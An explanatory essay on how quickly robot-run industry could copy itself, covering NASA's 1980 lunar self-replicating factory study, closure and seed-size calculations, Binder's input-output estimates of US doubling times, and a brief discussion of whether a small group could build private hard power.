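# Robots that build robot factories: how fast industry could copy itself, and whether a small group could start the process

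## How factories and robots could copy themselves

A self-replicating industrial base is a set of factories, machines, robots and power plants that together can make another such set. None exists yet. Industrial countries can reproduce their factories, but they need millions of workers to do it, and factories can't make workers. Researchers have taken up the idea again because AI may eventually replace those workers, by running robots as well as doing office work. Industrial output, which now takes decades to double, might then double in a year or even in months. This matters to economists because of its effect on growth, and to people who study war and politics because a country or company that can multiply its factories can use them to make many more weapons.

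### The sceptical argument and the reply

A small group could own the strongest AI in the world and still have no army, because coercion also requires weapons, vehicles, and people or machines to hold ground. The weapons, vehicles and machines come from factories, which take years to build. A small group here means a company, faction or circle of people that does not control a state or a national economy.

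The sceptic has good evidence. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Even with unlimited money, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Even during the Second World War, with the government paying, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Components add to the difficulty because, as Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* argues, nobody can expand the output of one advanced product without expanding the output of everything that goes into it.

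The journalist Timothy B. Lee similarly argues that robots can take years to spread even after they work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR, he points to Starship's small delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years before the debate but have not. He expects it to take ten to twenty years to go from the first humanoid robot that matches a human body to 100 million or more of them.

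The reply is that most of this is true of the first factory but not of later ones. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an AI strategy centre in Oxford, describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories, which then build more themselves. Denain and Rivière's figures can't show whether later factories would differ, because they assume that ordinary human engineers and workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière leave out robots building robots, which they treat as a later effect and expect to shorten their timelines once the first few waves of robots are at work.

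Labour limits how fast industry can grow. As Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a country that doubled its factories today would have nobody to staff the new ones. Countries therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces worn-out equipment. Robots that can do the work would lift that limit, because the economy could then manufacture workers as well as machines.

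The reply makes two claims. The first, that growth would compound, requires only that robots replace workers. The second, that years would shrink to months, also requires factories to be built, and to produce enough to replace the materials that went into them, much faster than they do now. Months is an optimistic estimate. With present-day technology and abundant AI labour, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double in roughly a year, and it expects doublings in days or weeks only after large technical advances.

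Both parts also assume that AI can run the robots. Binder thinks that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a machine, and he notes that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so the mechanical side is old. Cotra likewise suspects that today's humanoids are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. Lee, however, doubts that present robot hands come close to human ones, and he worries even more about repair, because a robot whose elbow motor grinds down after a week is of little use. His point about hands seems weaker, since he allows that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if engineers redesigned machines to suit them. Repair is a harder problem, because a robot that replaces a broken one adds nothing to growth, and if robots wear out faster than the base can make new ones, the base shrinks.

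### What it is that copies itself

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first rigorous account of a self-reproducing machine in the late 1940s. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), written for NASA, retells a version in which the machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and reads instructions from a tape. It picks up parts one at a time, throws back any the tape doesn't call for, and joins the rest together until it has built a duplicate. Then it copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on.

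An old objection to self-copying machines was that such a machine would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's machine avoids this by using the same tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a pattern to copy without interpreting it. This solved the logical problem but left much of the engineering open. The design assumes a sea of ready-made parts and, according to the history *From Idea to Reality*, makes no provision for fuel, energy or maintenance.

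Von Neumann also saw that self-reproduction becomes trivial if the parts are too large. The NASA team imagined a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. A factory where robots assemble other robots from purchased motors, gearboxes and chips is closer to that example than it looks, because most of the work has gone into making the parts.

For this reason, it helps to treat self-replication as a property of a whole industrial base. Forethought thinks individual robots probably won't copy themselves. It expects a range of machines, spread over many factories, to make parts for one another until together they have made a copy of every machine in the set. Most of these machines would not need to look like people.

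### Once round the loop

The circuit can begin at a mine. Excavators dig ore and trucks carry it to a smelter, which turns iron ore, coal and electricity into steel. Other plants make copper, aluminium, plastics and concrete. Machine tools then cut and press the metals and plastics into parts such as bearings, gears and motor housings. Some parts are much harder to make than others. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gearboxes in its joints that trade motor speed for force. Denain and Rivière found that reducers would run short before any other robot component.

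Factories assemble parts into machines such as presses, furnaces, cranes, excavators, and the machine tools that cut the parts. Cranes and excavators build new factory halls from concrete and steel. Building the hall is easier than the work that follows, when people or machines must install the production line, calibrate it and get the process to run reliably. Power plants supply electricity to every stage, and they are also made of steel, copper, concrete and machinery.

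Robots come from the same supply chain. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), Binder's longer study, compares the materials in a humanoid robot to those in a car: steel, aluminium, copper, plastics and electronics. The robots take over the labour at each stage, from driving the trucks to repairing the furnaces. AI running on computer chips directs them, so the loop must also include data centres and, to be complete, chip factories. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the chip plants; the new chips are used to train better AI, which designs better robots.

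Chip-making also shows that a factory needs know-how as well as machines. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the equipment and textbooks behind, restarting production could take decades, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who know which setting a particular machine needs. Cotra answers that companies have a strong profit motive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could recover the rest by trial and error. Nobody has tested this, so for now the list of things a base must be able to reproduce should include control, meaning the ability to run its machines, as well as steel and power.

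### Seed, closure, lag and doubling time

Building a steel mill takes steel, and building a power plant takes parts from factories that run on power. The loop therefore needs a seed, the first set of industrial equipment and robots, whose size can be measured in tonnes or dollars. The NASA team proposed landing a 100-ton seed on the Moon.

Whether a seed can grow without outside help depends on its closure, the share of the materials, parts, energy and labour for a copy that it can supply itself. It must import the rest for every copy. If it makes everything except its chips, its chip bill doubles each time it doubles in size. In its lunar study, NASA worked out how even small gaps in closure limit growth.

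Construction lag is the time between committing materials to a plant and the plant's first output. It differs from the doubling time, which is how long the industrial base takes to double its productive capacity. Suppose a factory needs 18 months to produce the materials and machines for a second factory, and building the second one takes another six months, so the first copy is finished after two years. Building twice as fast would save only three months, because most of the time goes into making the materials and machines. But lags do more harm as growth speeds up. If an economy doubles every ten months, steel tied up in a two-year building project produces nothing while the economy doubles more than twice.

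If the doubling time stays constant, capacity grows by a simple formula:

K(t) = K₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here K₀ is the capacity of the seed, t is the time since the start, and T is the doubling time. Economists often use a continuous growth rate g instead, in which case T is 0.693/g. Ten doublings multiply capacity by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which takes ten years if T is one year and ten months if T is one month. Starting with a seed twice as large saves only one doubling.

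The formula gives smoother growth than any real case would show. A seed with one steel mill, for example, grows in jumps as each new plant opens. T also depends on what the owners do with the output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of factories that could double in number every two years if all their output went to new factories, but that devote only three-quarters of it to this. The stock then grows by 75 per cent every two years and takes about two and a half years to double. Better technology would shorten T as growth continued.

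### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on the subject often shift between three claims: that a whole economy could double fast, that a small part of an economy could do so alone, and that a small group could do so without interference. The evidence for each claim is different.

The claim that a whole economy could copy itself has the most support. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise the growth rate dramatically even if AI did no research. A large industrial country already has most of the mines, smelters and power plants it needs, and can trade for the rest, but at first it has them in the wrong proportions. Binder shows in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* that the United States makes too many consumer goods, and too little machinery and raw metal, to grow at its fastest possible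 rate right away. American industrial statistics provide evidence on how fast such an economy could copy itself. Solar power provides evidence on whether the energy supply could keep up, and copper mines in Arizona and nickel production in Indonesia provide evidence on whether the ore supply could.

It is more doubtful that a small part of the economy could grow alone. Sceptics often argue that automating a share X of an economy can raise its output by a factor of at most 1/(1 − X), because the remaining work holds everything else back. If X is 90 per cent, the limit is tenfold. *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline* (2026), an essay by a manufacturing engineer on the forum LessWrong, rejects the assumption that all sectors must grow in step. Mines and machine shops do not need ten times as many doctors to produce ten times as much steel. An automated core of mining and manufacturing could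 grow by itself and trade for the few things it could not make, such as semiconductors or rare earths.

A commenter on the essay replied that nearly every industry lies within a few steps of steel, concrete and copper wire, so a core able to make all these staples at competitive prices would have to match the economy of a large country. The engineer conceded that the core would be very big, but thought it would be far smaller than today's manufacturing, most of which serves consumers. The answer depends on the size of the smallest loop that closes, which neither of them could estimate. NASA's lunar factory is the most detailed attempt to design such a loop. On a much smaller scale, the RepRap is a working 3D printer that makes some of its own parts. The robot factories of the Chinese companies UBTECH and XPeng show how much of a robot its maker still buys from others.

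A small group that tried to start this process might face objections from other people. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, distinguished several routes to power. In a military coup, plotters take over an existing army. In what he calls "self-built hard power", they create their own armed forces and the economic strength behind them. Only the second of these routes depends on factories that copy themselves. Rulers have always needed many people to collect taxes and carry guns, and those people could refuse, but obedient machines doing the same work could not.

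In its summary of the interview, 80,000 Hours suggests that a private army of perhaps 10,000 obedient military drones could be enough to seize power. If so, the group would need only one good factory, not an industrial explosion. But that number can be enough only if most of the regular forces stand aside. The war in Ukraine continued even after production of small attack drones for it passed two million a year. A group that expected resistance on that scale would need an industrial base, with suppliers, power lines and building sites that officials can see.

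Most writing on fast growth leaves this problem out. MacAskill and Moorhouse give lead times of one to three years for power plants and advanced factories, not counting permit delays. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* deliberately sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force. Binder, however, argues that regulation could not stop an industrial explosion, because some government would allow it for the profits. That supports the claim about whole economies but does little to support the claim about a small group, because the government that let the group in would know it was growing.

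The number of people the group still needs may matter as much as the number of robots. Binder is not worried if humans must do one task in twenty, because production could still grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is reassuring for a national economy, but a small group would have to hire those workers, and any of them could tell outsiders or quit. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. She would watch for that number to fall to thousands or hundreds, when a few willing or coerced helpers might be enough.

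The permits and power supply at sites run by the carmaker Tesla and the AI company xAI help show how far a rich and determined company can hurry its builders and regulators. Weimar Germany's hidden rearmament and the West German rocket firm OTRAG help show whether other states notice such projects and how they respond. Comparing one company with the world economy can help estimate how long the company would have to grow before it could no longer be stopped. The most speculative case is molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of making things with molecule-sized machines that place atoms or molecules in chosen positions. If it worked, a complete seed might be small enough to hide.

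## NASA's self-copying lunar factory

In 1979 a working group advising NASA considered, as a sample problem, how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. The job would take 6,000 years with 100 tonnes of ordinary machinery, but less than 20 if the machinery could first copy itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes how this idea led to a ten-week summer study in 1980. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, pressed the participants to take self-copying machines seriously, and four of them left another team to design a self-copying factory. The study took about 10,000 hours of work and cost less than $1 million. NASA never funded a follow-up and nobody has built such a factory, so the design's figures for size and speed are still estimates.

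### The 100-tonne seed

The seed would land in a pod and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would dig soil from a pit around the disc and carry it to the chemical sector, where hydrofluoric acid and further steps would separate it into metals, silicon and other elements. In the parts sector, a robot would make plaster moulds for aluminium parts, and a laser would trim the castings that needed a finer finish. Assembly robots would join the parts into machines, and mobile robots would install these at the edge of the disc, so the factory would grow outwards. A canopy of solar cells over the whole site would supply its electricity.

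Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for the first seed:

| Part of the seed | Mass in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Chemical sector | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Parts sector, without electronics | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1–7.2 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The range includes 100 tonnes, which the team chose as a trial value partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much. It chose a replication time of one year in much the same way. It then estimated how much machinery and power the seed would need to make 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year. The result shows that a 100-tonne seed and a one-year replication time are roughly compatible, but it is not evidence that a real factory would take a year.

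In the team's growth table, a working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory has to stop during the lunar night. If every factory builds its own copy, there are 512 factories after ten working years, and together they make 51,200 tonnes a year. The team also gives a higher figure for the same period, about a million tonnes a year, by assuming that all the existing factories work together on the next one. Each new factory then starts work sooner, and the time needed to reach N factories is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N working years. Capacity grows about 2.7-fold each working year instead of doubling. Neither calculation allows for machines wearing out.

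### Eighty-four elements or eighteen

Whether the factory could copy itself in a year depends mostly on what it is made of. U.S. industry commonly uses 84 chemical elements. According to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the study, a lunar factory that extracted all 84 would need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. Many of them are so rare in lunar soil that the robots would have to process enormous amounts of it to obtain a few kilograms.

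The team measured this with an extraction ratio, R, the kilograms of soil that the factory must process for each kilogram of new factory. For a single element,

R = (element's share of the factory) ÷ (element's share of the soil × fraction recovered)

If the plant extracts the elements from the same soil one after another, the element with the highest ratio sets R for the whole factory. For example, the design needs about 200 kilograms of hydrogen for a 100-tonne factory, or 0.2 per cent of its mass, and lunar soil contains about 0.005 per cent. Even with no losses, the robots must process 40 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of factory, or 4,000 tonnes for each copy.

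With 84 elements, R rises to 2,984, and a copy requires about 300,000 tonnes of soil. The team therefore looked for the shortest list that would still work. It started with the materials the machines needed, added the chemicals needed to produce them, then the chemicals needed to produce those, and continued until the list stopped growing. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 other process chemicals, with an R of 45. Copper is not on the list, so the factory uses aluminium wire insulated with thread spun from molten basalt. To make sulphuric acid, it uses a catalyst such as iron oxide instead of platinum, which was once the usual choice.

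Most of this effort goes into the last few per cent of closure. All the lists the team compared, including the one with 84 elements, reach 90 per cent closure by mass with an R between 2 and 14. Reaching 100 per cent takes ten to a thousand times as much soil. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and send the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

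### What the team had not shown

A factory has qualitative closure if it can make every kind of thing it needs, and quantitative closure if it can make enough of each. Suppose a copy needs 1,000 ball bearings. A factory that can make only 600 has qualitative closure for bearings but not quantitative closure. The factory must also make its parts fast enough, which the team called throughput closure. If making the 1,000 bearings takes three years, the factory can't copy itself in one year.

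The team made its strongest case on materials. It named a chemical route to nearly everything on its list, but could not specify one for boron without knowing which lunar minerals contain it. It checked only the elements most likely to run short, which did not prove quantitative closure because that would have required an account of every element in every machine. Of the elements it checked, hydrogen was the critical one. The design uses the year's entire hydrogen supply of 200 kilograms and allows only 5 per cent of that for spills and other losses, so a bad leak could stop the factory from growing.

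The evidence is thinner for parts. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, another appendix, says a full parts list would have taken tens of thousands of hours to compile. The team instead assumed that a typical part weighs 100 grams, which gives about a million parts, and guessed that these come in about 1,000 kinds. The casting robot would have to shape a mould every 30 seconds all year. The team argued that casting, laser cutting and two other processes can make the bolts, shafts, pipes and springs found in most machines, and so could probably make the factory's parts too. That is plausible for a bracket but much less so for a laser, and the team could not settle whether the factory could make and assemble its own lasers.

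Electronics are a larger gap. The seed's total mass leaves out the plant that would make them. The appendix puts this plant at 7 tonnes, based on a private estimate, and adding it would not change the total much. But chip-making needs pure materials, clean rooms and precise machines, and the study did not show that 7 tonnes of equipment could also make replacements for all of those.

By the team's estimates, controlling the factory looks comparatively easy. It needed about 2 gigabytes of computer capacity to run and 34 gigabytes to store its own description, which would fit on an ordinary phone today. These figures cover data such as valve settings, the shapes of parts and a map of the floor, but they don't show that software could find and mend a burst pipe, which the design leaves to mobile repair robots. According to the appendix, suitable automation would be available within 10 to 20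 years if somebody funded it. The team also considered having people on Earth operate the machines remotely. Capable AI would provide the automation, but the hydrogen and the parts list would still be missing.

The team proposed a four-phase experiment to find out. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and the copy would have to do the same to prove that it could also replicate. Second, the robot would also assemble other useful products. Third, it would receive only feedstock, such as metal bars and sheets, and would have to make the parts and the machines that produce them. Fourth, it would start from soil and ore. The team expected the third phase to be much harder than the first two, and the fourth to be the hardest.

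### Why imports keep doubling

Importing the last 5 per cent sounds like a modest concession. For one copy it is, but the imports grow as fast as the factory. If the seed has mass K₀ and closure C, the nth doubling adds K₀ × 2ⁿ⁻¹ tonnes of new factory, and the imports for it are

M = (1 − C) × K₀ × 2ⁿ⁻¹

For a 100-tonne seed this gives:

| Doubling | New factory, tonnes | Imports at 95% closure, tonnes | Imports at 99% closure, tonnes |
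|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 5th | 1,600 | 80 | 16 |
| 10th | 51,200 | 2,560 | 512 |
| 15th | 1,638,400 | 81,920 | 16,384 |

Over the first ten doublings, a factory with 95 per cent closure imports 5,115 tonnes, more than 50 times the mass of the seed. Raising closure to 99 per cent cuts imports at every stage to a fifth, but they return to their old level 2.3 doublings later, because 2 to the power of 2.3 is about 5. At one doubling a year, the engineering needed to get from 95 to 99 per cent only delays the same imports by a little over two years.

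The supply of imports may also be limited. If outside suppliers can deliver no more than 100 tonnes a year, a factory with 95 per cent closure can add at most 100 ÷ 0.05, or 2,000 tonnes a year, however large it has become. Once it reaches that limit, it grows by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling.

### Landing 12 tonnes instead of 100

A later NASA group, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), looked for a way to avoid both the heavy seed and the endless imports. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* starts with 7.7 tonnes of equipment that cannot copy itself: five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers, power equipment and three humanoid robots operated remotely from Earth. This equipment makes a second generation of machines out of crude alloys, and these machines have to be 2.5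 times as heavy to do the same work. Each later generation makes better materials and more complicated machines.

Under the plan, all the electronics come from Earth at first. Lunar industry makes 90 per cent of them in the third generation, 95 in the fourth, 99 in the fifth and all of them in the sixth, but imports all its computer chips until the fifth. When the group ran its model without local chip-making, the mass that rockets had to deliver grew exponentially, as the formula above predicts.

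The group reports two main cases. If the machines always work at full speed, rockets must land 41 tonnes in total, and the Moon ends up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. If they work at half speed, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years is enough, but the result is only 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. The slower plan needs less cargo because the industry stays at about 100 tonnes while it depends on imported electronics, and grows quickly only once it can make its own. It falls about eight years behind the faster plan.

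Both cases depend on how fast the printers work. The model assumes 0.5 kilograms an hour, but commercial printers at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. Metzger and colleagues say that at those speeds a generation could take as long as ten years to make the next. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, also distinguishes a factory's nominal output from the output that passes inspection. Eight printers working at the assumed speed, with sunlight 70 per cent of the time, would make 24.5 tonnes a year. At 0.1 kilograms an hour, with sunlight 40 per cent of the time and one part in five rejected, they would make 2.2 tonnes. The crude second set weighs about 19 tonnes, so making it at the lower rate would take more than eight years instead of less than one.

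Printing is an unusually slow way to shape metal, though, and Metzger and colleagues expected to cast many of the parts instead. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, compares industrial machines by how long each takes to produce its own weight in products. A machine that makes steel pipe takes two days, and machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days. Shubov expects a whole chain of such machines to take 12 to 20 days. If that is right, shaping metal need not limit growth to one doubling a year. But a machine that produces its own weight in pipe has not copied itself, and Shubov's factory still gets its most complicated machinery from Earth. He thinks designing the system to shape and assemble parts may take hundreds of thousands of expert-years.

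Worn-out machines also have to be replaced, which slows growth. In Turyshev's model of a settlement that receives 3,000 tonnes of new equipment a year, these replacements lengthen construction from 9 years to about 13. At 1,000 tonnes a year, the settlement never reaches its planned size because replacements use up too much of the supply. A self-copying factory would stall in the same way if its output were too low.

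### How small a seed could be

Later estimates of the smallest seed vary widely, mainly because they describe different things. *Are self replicating machines feasible* uses a seed of one tonne, but only to calculate launch costs. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) aims for an eight-tonne probe that would make a limited number of robots, some fairly primitive tools and the frame of a space station. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) notes that an earlier factory design assumed only 80 per cent closure, and that a fully closed factory would need more kinds of machinery and would therefore weigh more.

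*Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (Gitik, 2018) defines a seed as any subset of a colony's machines that can make the whole colony. The smallest seed may be the whole colony, as it is when none of the machines can be made by the others.

The NASA team could scale down the design of its seed factory by shrinking every part in proportion, but only until one part reached its minimum practical size. The design used two acid plants of 1,250 kilograms each, and the smallest workable plant weighed about 1,000 kilograms. The whole factory could therefore shrink by only about a fifth before the acid plants reached their minimum size.

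A design for Earth has the same problem on a larger scale. The online essay *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes the Autofac, a 50-kilogram metal box full of small machine tools and robot arms. The essay estimates that an Autofac could copy itself every five weeks. The estimate starts with the year or so a machinist needs to build a machine shop, divides it by five because the tools are one-fifth normal size and work faster, divides by four because the robot never rests, and doubles the result because the robot is clumsy. But the Autofac needs ready-made steel and a one-kilogram "starter pack" that includes its electronics.

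A colony of Autofacs would need a steel mill to make its own steel, and a mill can't be tiny. Halving the width of a mass of molten steel cuts its volume to an eighth but its surface only to a quarter, so it loses heat twice as fast for its weight. The essay's guess is that the smallest sensible melt is a cubic metre. A mill that made five of these a day would supply 15,000 Autofacs, which together weigh 750 tonnes. A smaller colony could have a mill, but it would be idle most of the time, and a few tiny machines would have to build and repair it.

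The seed therefore can't be smaller than the largest plant that cannot be divided, unless the owners buy that plant's product or redesign their machines to do without it. Chips may be a harder case than steel. In Metzger and colleagues' model, the lunar industry can't make chips until it has built 80 tonnes of construction equipment, ten times the mass of everything in the first landing, to put up dust-free laboratories. The Autofac essay avoids chipmaking by including chips in a starter pack that owners buy for each Autofac, so a billion Autofacs would need a billion packs, or a million tonnes.

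### The same factory on Earth

Much of the NASA design deals with problems that don't exist on Earth. Here, water supplies hydrogen, the air supplies oxygen and nitrogen, and ores and scrap contain far more of the useful metals than lunar soil does. A factory on Earth doesn't need to limit itself to 18 elements, because it can buy the other 66. Its seed also doesn't have to travel by rocket, which limited NASA's to 100 tonnes, so its owners could start with a full-sized steel mill.

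But a factory on Earth also has much less reason for closure. Metzger and colleagues put launch costs at about $10,000 a kilogram to low orbit, and a kilogram on the Moon requires about four in orbit, so delivering bearings there would cost about $40,000 a kilogram. A factory on Earth can order them from a supplier that makes them by the million. An ordinary company would therefore buy many of its parts, and only a group that wanted independence from suppliers would have reason to pay to make them itself.

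A factory on Earth can also pay for imported parts by selling some of what it makes. Suppose those parts make up 30 per cent of the cost of a copy, and the factory produces goods worth its own cost every year. It can sell 30 per cent of its output to buy the parts, use the rest for the copy, and still double in a year. This works only while customers will buy twice as much each year as the year before at the same price. Freitas and Gilbreath mention a proposal for self-copying machines that extract gold from seawater, and note that the machines would soon make gold too common to be worth much. Competitors with similar factories would drive prices down sooner.

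The team thought that self-copying machines on Earth would need international controls and agreed operating areas. It retold a story by the physicist Freeman Dyson in which a machine that builds itself from desert rock spreads across the western United States and produces ten times the country's electricity. In the story, Congress licenses the machine after a bitter debate and requires it to restore the landscape of any site it abandons. Metzger and colleagues expect that the first nation to control a lunar industry like the one they propose will keep a permanent lead in industrial power over any nation that starts later, which they describe as a significant national security risk.

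## How fast the US economy could copy itself

The NASA team had to estimate its factory's speed from an unbuilt design. The United States already has steel mills, machine shops and power plants, and its statisticians record what each industry uses. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used these records to estimate how fast industry could grow if machines did all the work and their owners reinvested everything. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he finds that industry could double in about a year using 2017 production methods.

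### An economy with two industries

Binder needs to know three things about each industry: what it buys, how much equipment it needs, and how fast that equipment wears out. An imaginary economy with two industries shows how these determine a growth rate.

Suppose steel mills and machine shops use the same kind of machine. In a mill, one machine makes 16 tonnes of steel a year. In a shop, one machine builds 1.6 new machines a year, each of which takes 10 tonnes of steel to build. A tenth of all machines wear out every year. For simplicity, this example treats ore and labour as free.

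Suppose an economy has 100 machines, 50 in the mills and 50 in the shops. The mills make 800 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the shops to build 80 machines. Ten of those replace worn-out machines, and the other 70 add to the total. The growth rate is therefore 0.7 a year, and the economy doubles in 0.693/0.7 years, or about one year.

In this example, an even split gives the fastest growth. With 80 machines in the shops and 20 in the mills, the mills would make enough steel for only 32 new machines a year. After replacements, the economy would grow at 0.22 a year and take more than three years to double. With the numbers reversed, the shops would again build only 32 machines a year, and three-quarters of the steel would go unused. So the economy has a maximum growth rate, and only one mix of industries reaches it.

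The same accounting works for any number of industries. For each product,

output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use

where g is the growth rate. For machines in the example, this gives 80 = 0 + 10 + 0.7 × 100. With many products, economists write it as

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists what each industry produces. For each unit of output, table A gives what an industry buys, B gives the equipment it needs, and D gives the equipment it must replace each year. Von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine, worked out how to find the highest g at which all these equations can hold at once. Economists call this rate the von Neumann growth rate.

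### The same calculation with 398 industries

Binder takes A from the US input-output tables, the official statistics on what each industry buys from every other. An entry might be the amount of electricity an aluminium smelter buys for each dollar of aluminium it sells. He uses the 2017 tables, which give him 398 industries, and combines them with government records of each industry's buildings and equipment. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year, and structures 2 to 4 per cent. He adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that private industry relies on, which raises the total stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

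The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder notes that in 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But Leontief was forecasting an economy in which people still did the work, while Binder uses the tables for one with no workers and a very different mix of industries.

If labour were free and plants ran as they do today, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year and double in about 1.1 years. But most plants are idle for part of the week. If they ran around the clock and stopped only for maintenance and similar pauses, as in a wartime emergency, the economy would double in about ten months. If they never stopped, it would double in six months. Binder expects a robot economy's doubling time to fall between these last two figures, because robots could maintain machines faster than people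 do, but cutting tools would still wear out and furnaces would still need to cool.

The result does not depend much on the choice of country. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures look unreliable, doubling times ranged from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany. He couldn't find reliable data for China, but told a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that he would expect somewhat faster growth there because Chinese production uses more labour.

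### What slows it down

The economy has to make the robots and computers that replace workers. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and, because it works day and night, replaces about four full-time workers. An AI server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. These costs reduce growth at emergency use only a little, from 0.85 to 0.79 a year. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth would fall to 0.46 a year and doubling would take a year and a half.

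Computing costs could be more than ten times higher than Binder assumes. His figure rests on an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith of how much computing matches a human brain, and Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. Binder accepts that growth could be much slower if computing cost a thousand times more, but he doubts that the cost would stay that high for long.

Mines also need more machinery as the best deposits run out. Binder estimates that metal mines would need between one and a half and three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. This lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02, because metal mining uses a small share of industry's equipment. Oil and gas have a much larger effect on growth. If their equipment needs rose fivefold, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Binder also estimates that building an economy five times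 the present size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels of oil, and that only about 1,500 billion barrels are recoverable with current technology.

For his headline figure, Binder represents all of this by doubling the equipment needs of every mining and drilling industry, which lowers growth to 0.70. That reduction seems too small for an economy that stops burning fossil fuels. When he models such an economy directly, at the costs he expects for 2030, growth is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Doubling would then take 1.4 to 1.5 years even if building took no time. A commenter pointed out that four hours of storage won't last a night, and Binder agreed. In his later article, he says an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

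The last factor is the delay during construction. Steel and concrete reach a building site gradually, so if a factory takes a year to build, the average beam is on site for about six months before the factory is finished. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment. In the two-industry example, a six-month delay for every machine would lengthen the doubling time from 12 months to 16.

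The table gives doubling times in months, with each row adding to the one above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants used as today | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| More costly mining and fuel | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction lags | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output consumed | 36 | 26 | 15 |

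Binder's main result, in the fourth row, is 14 months (1.2 years) at emergency use and nine months if plants run every hour of the week. The last row illustrates what happens if owners also spend some of the output on themselves. How much they would spend is hard to predict, but Binder thinks competition would push them to reinvest. If two countries start out equal and could both grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce about twice as much as the other after two years.

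### Starting from the wrong mix

These doubling times assume an economy that already has the best mix of industries, and the United States is far from it. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output but would make up 17 per cent in the fastest-growing economy. Primary metals would rise from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent and construction from about 5 to 20 per cent. Robots would be only 1.4 per cent of output and data centres 0.5 per cent. The United States is like the two-industry economy with too few machines in the shops, except that much of its capital is in houses, hospitals and stores.

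In the second part of the study, Binder estimates how long the change would take. He groups the economy into 71 industries and imagines a planner who decides what to build while letting people consume as much as they do today. He measures progress by energy output because every industry needs energy and because energy is the slowest to expand of the industries that matter for growth.

At emergency use, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. The next doubling takes 1.4 years and the third takes 1.1, by which point the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small and the planner can divert a lot of resources to them. Energy takes longer because it is already a large industry, which leaves fewer resources to divert to it, and because power plants need a lot of equipment. Realistic construction lags extend energy's first doubling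 to about four years. If owners also reinvest no more than half of output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

Tearing down buildings that a growing economy doesn't need and reusing their materials would save a few months at most. Most of these buildings are still in use, and much of the rest is housing, which is little help in building a factory.

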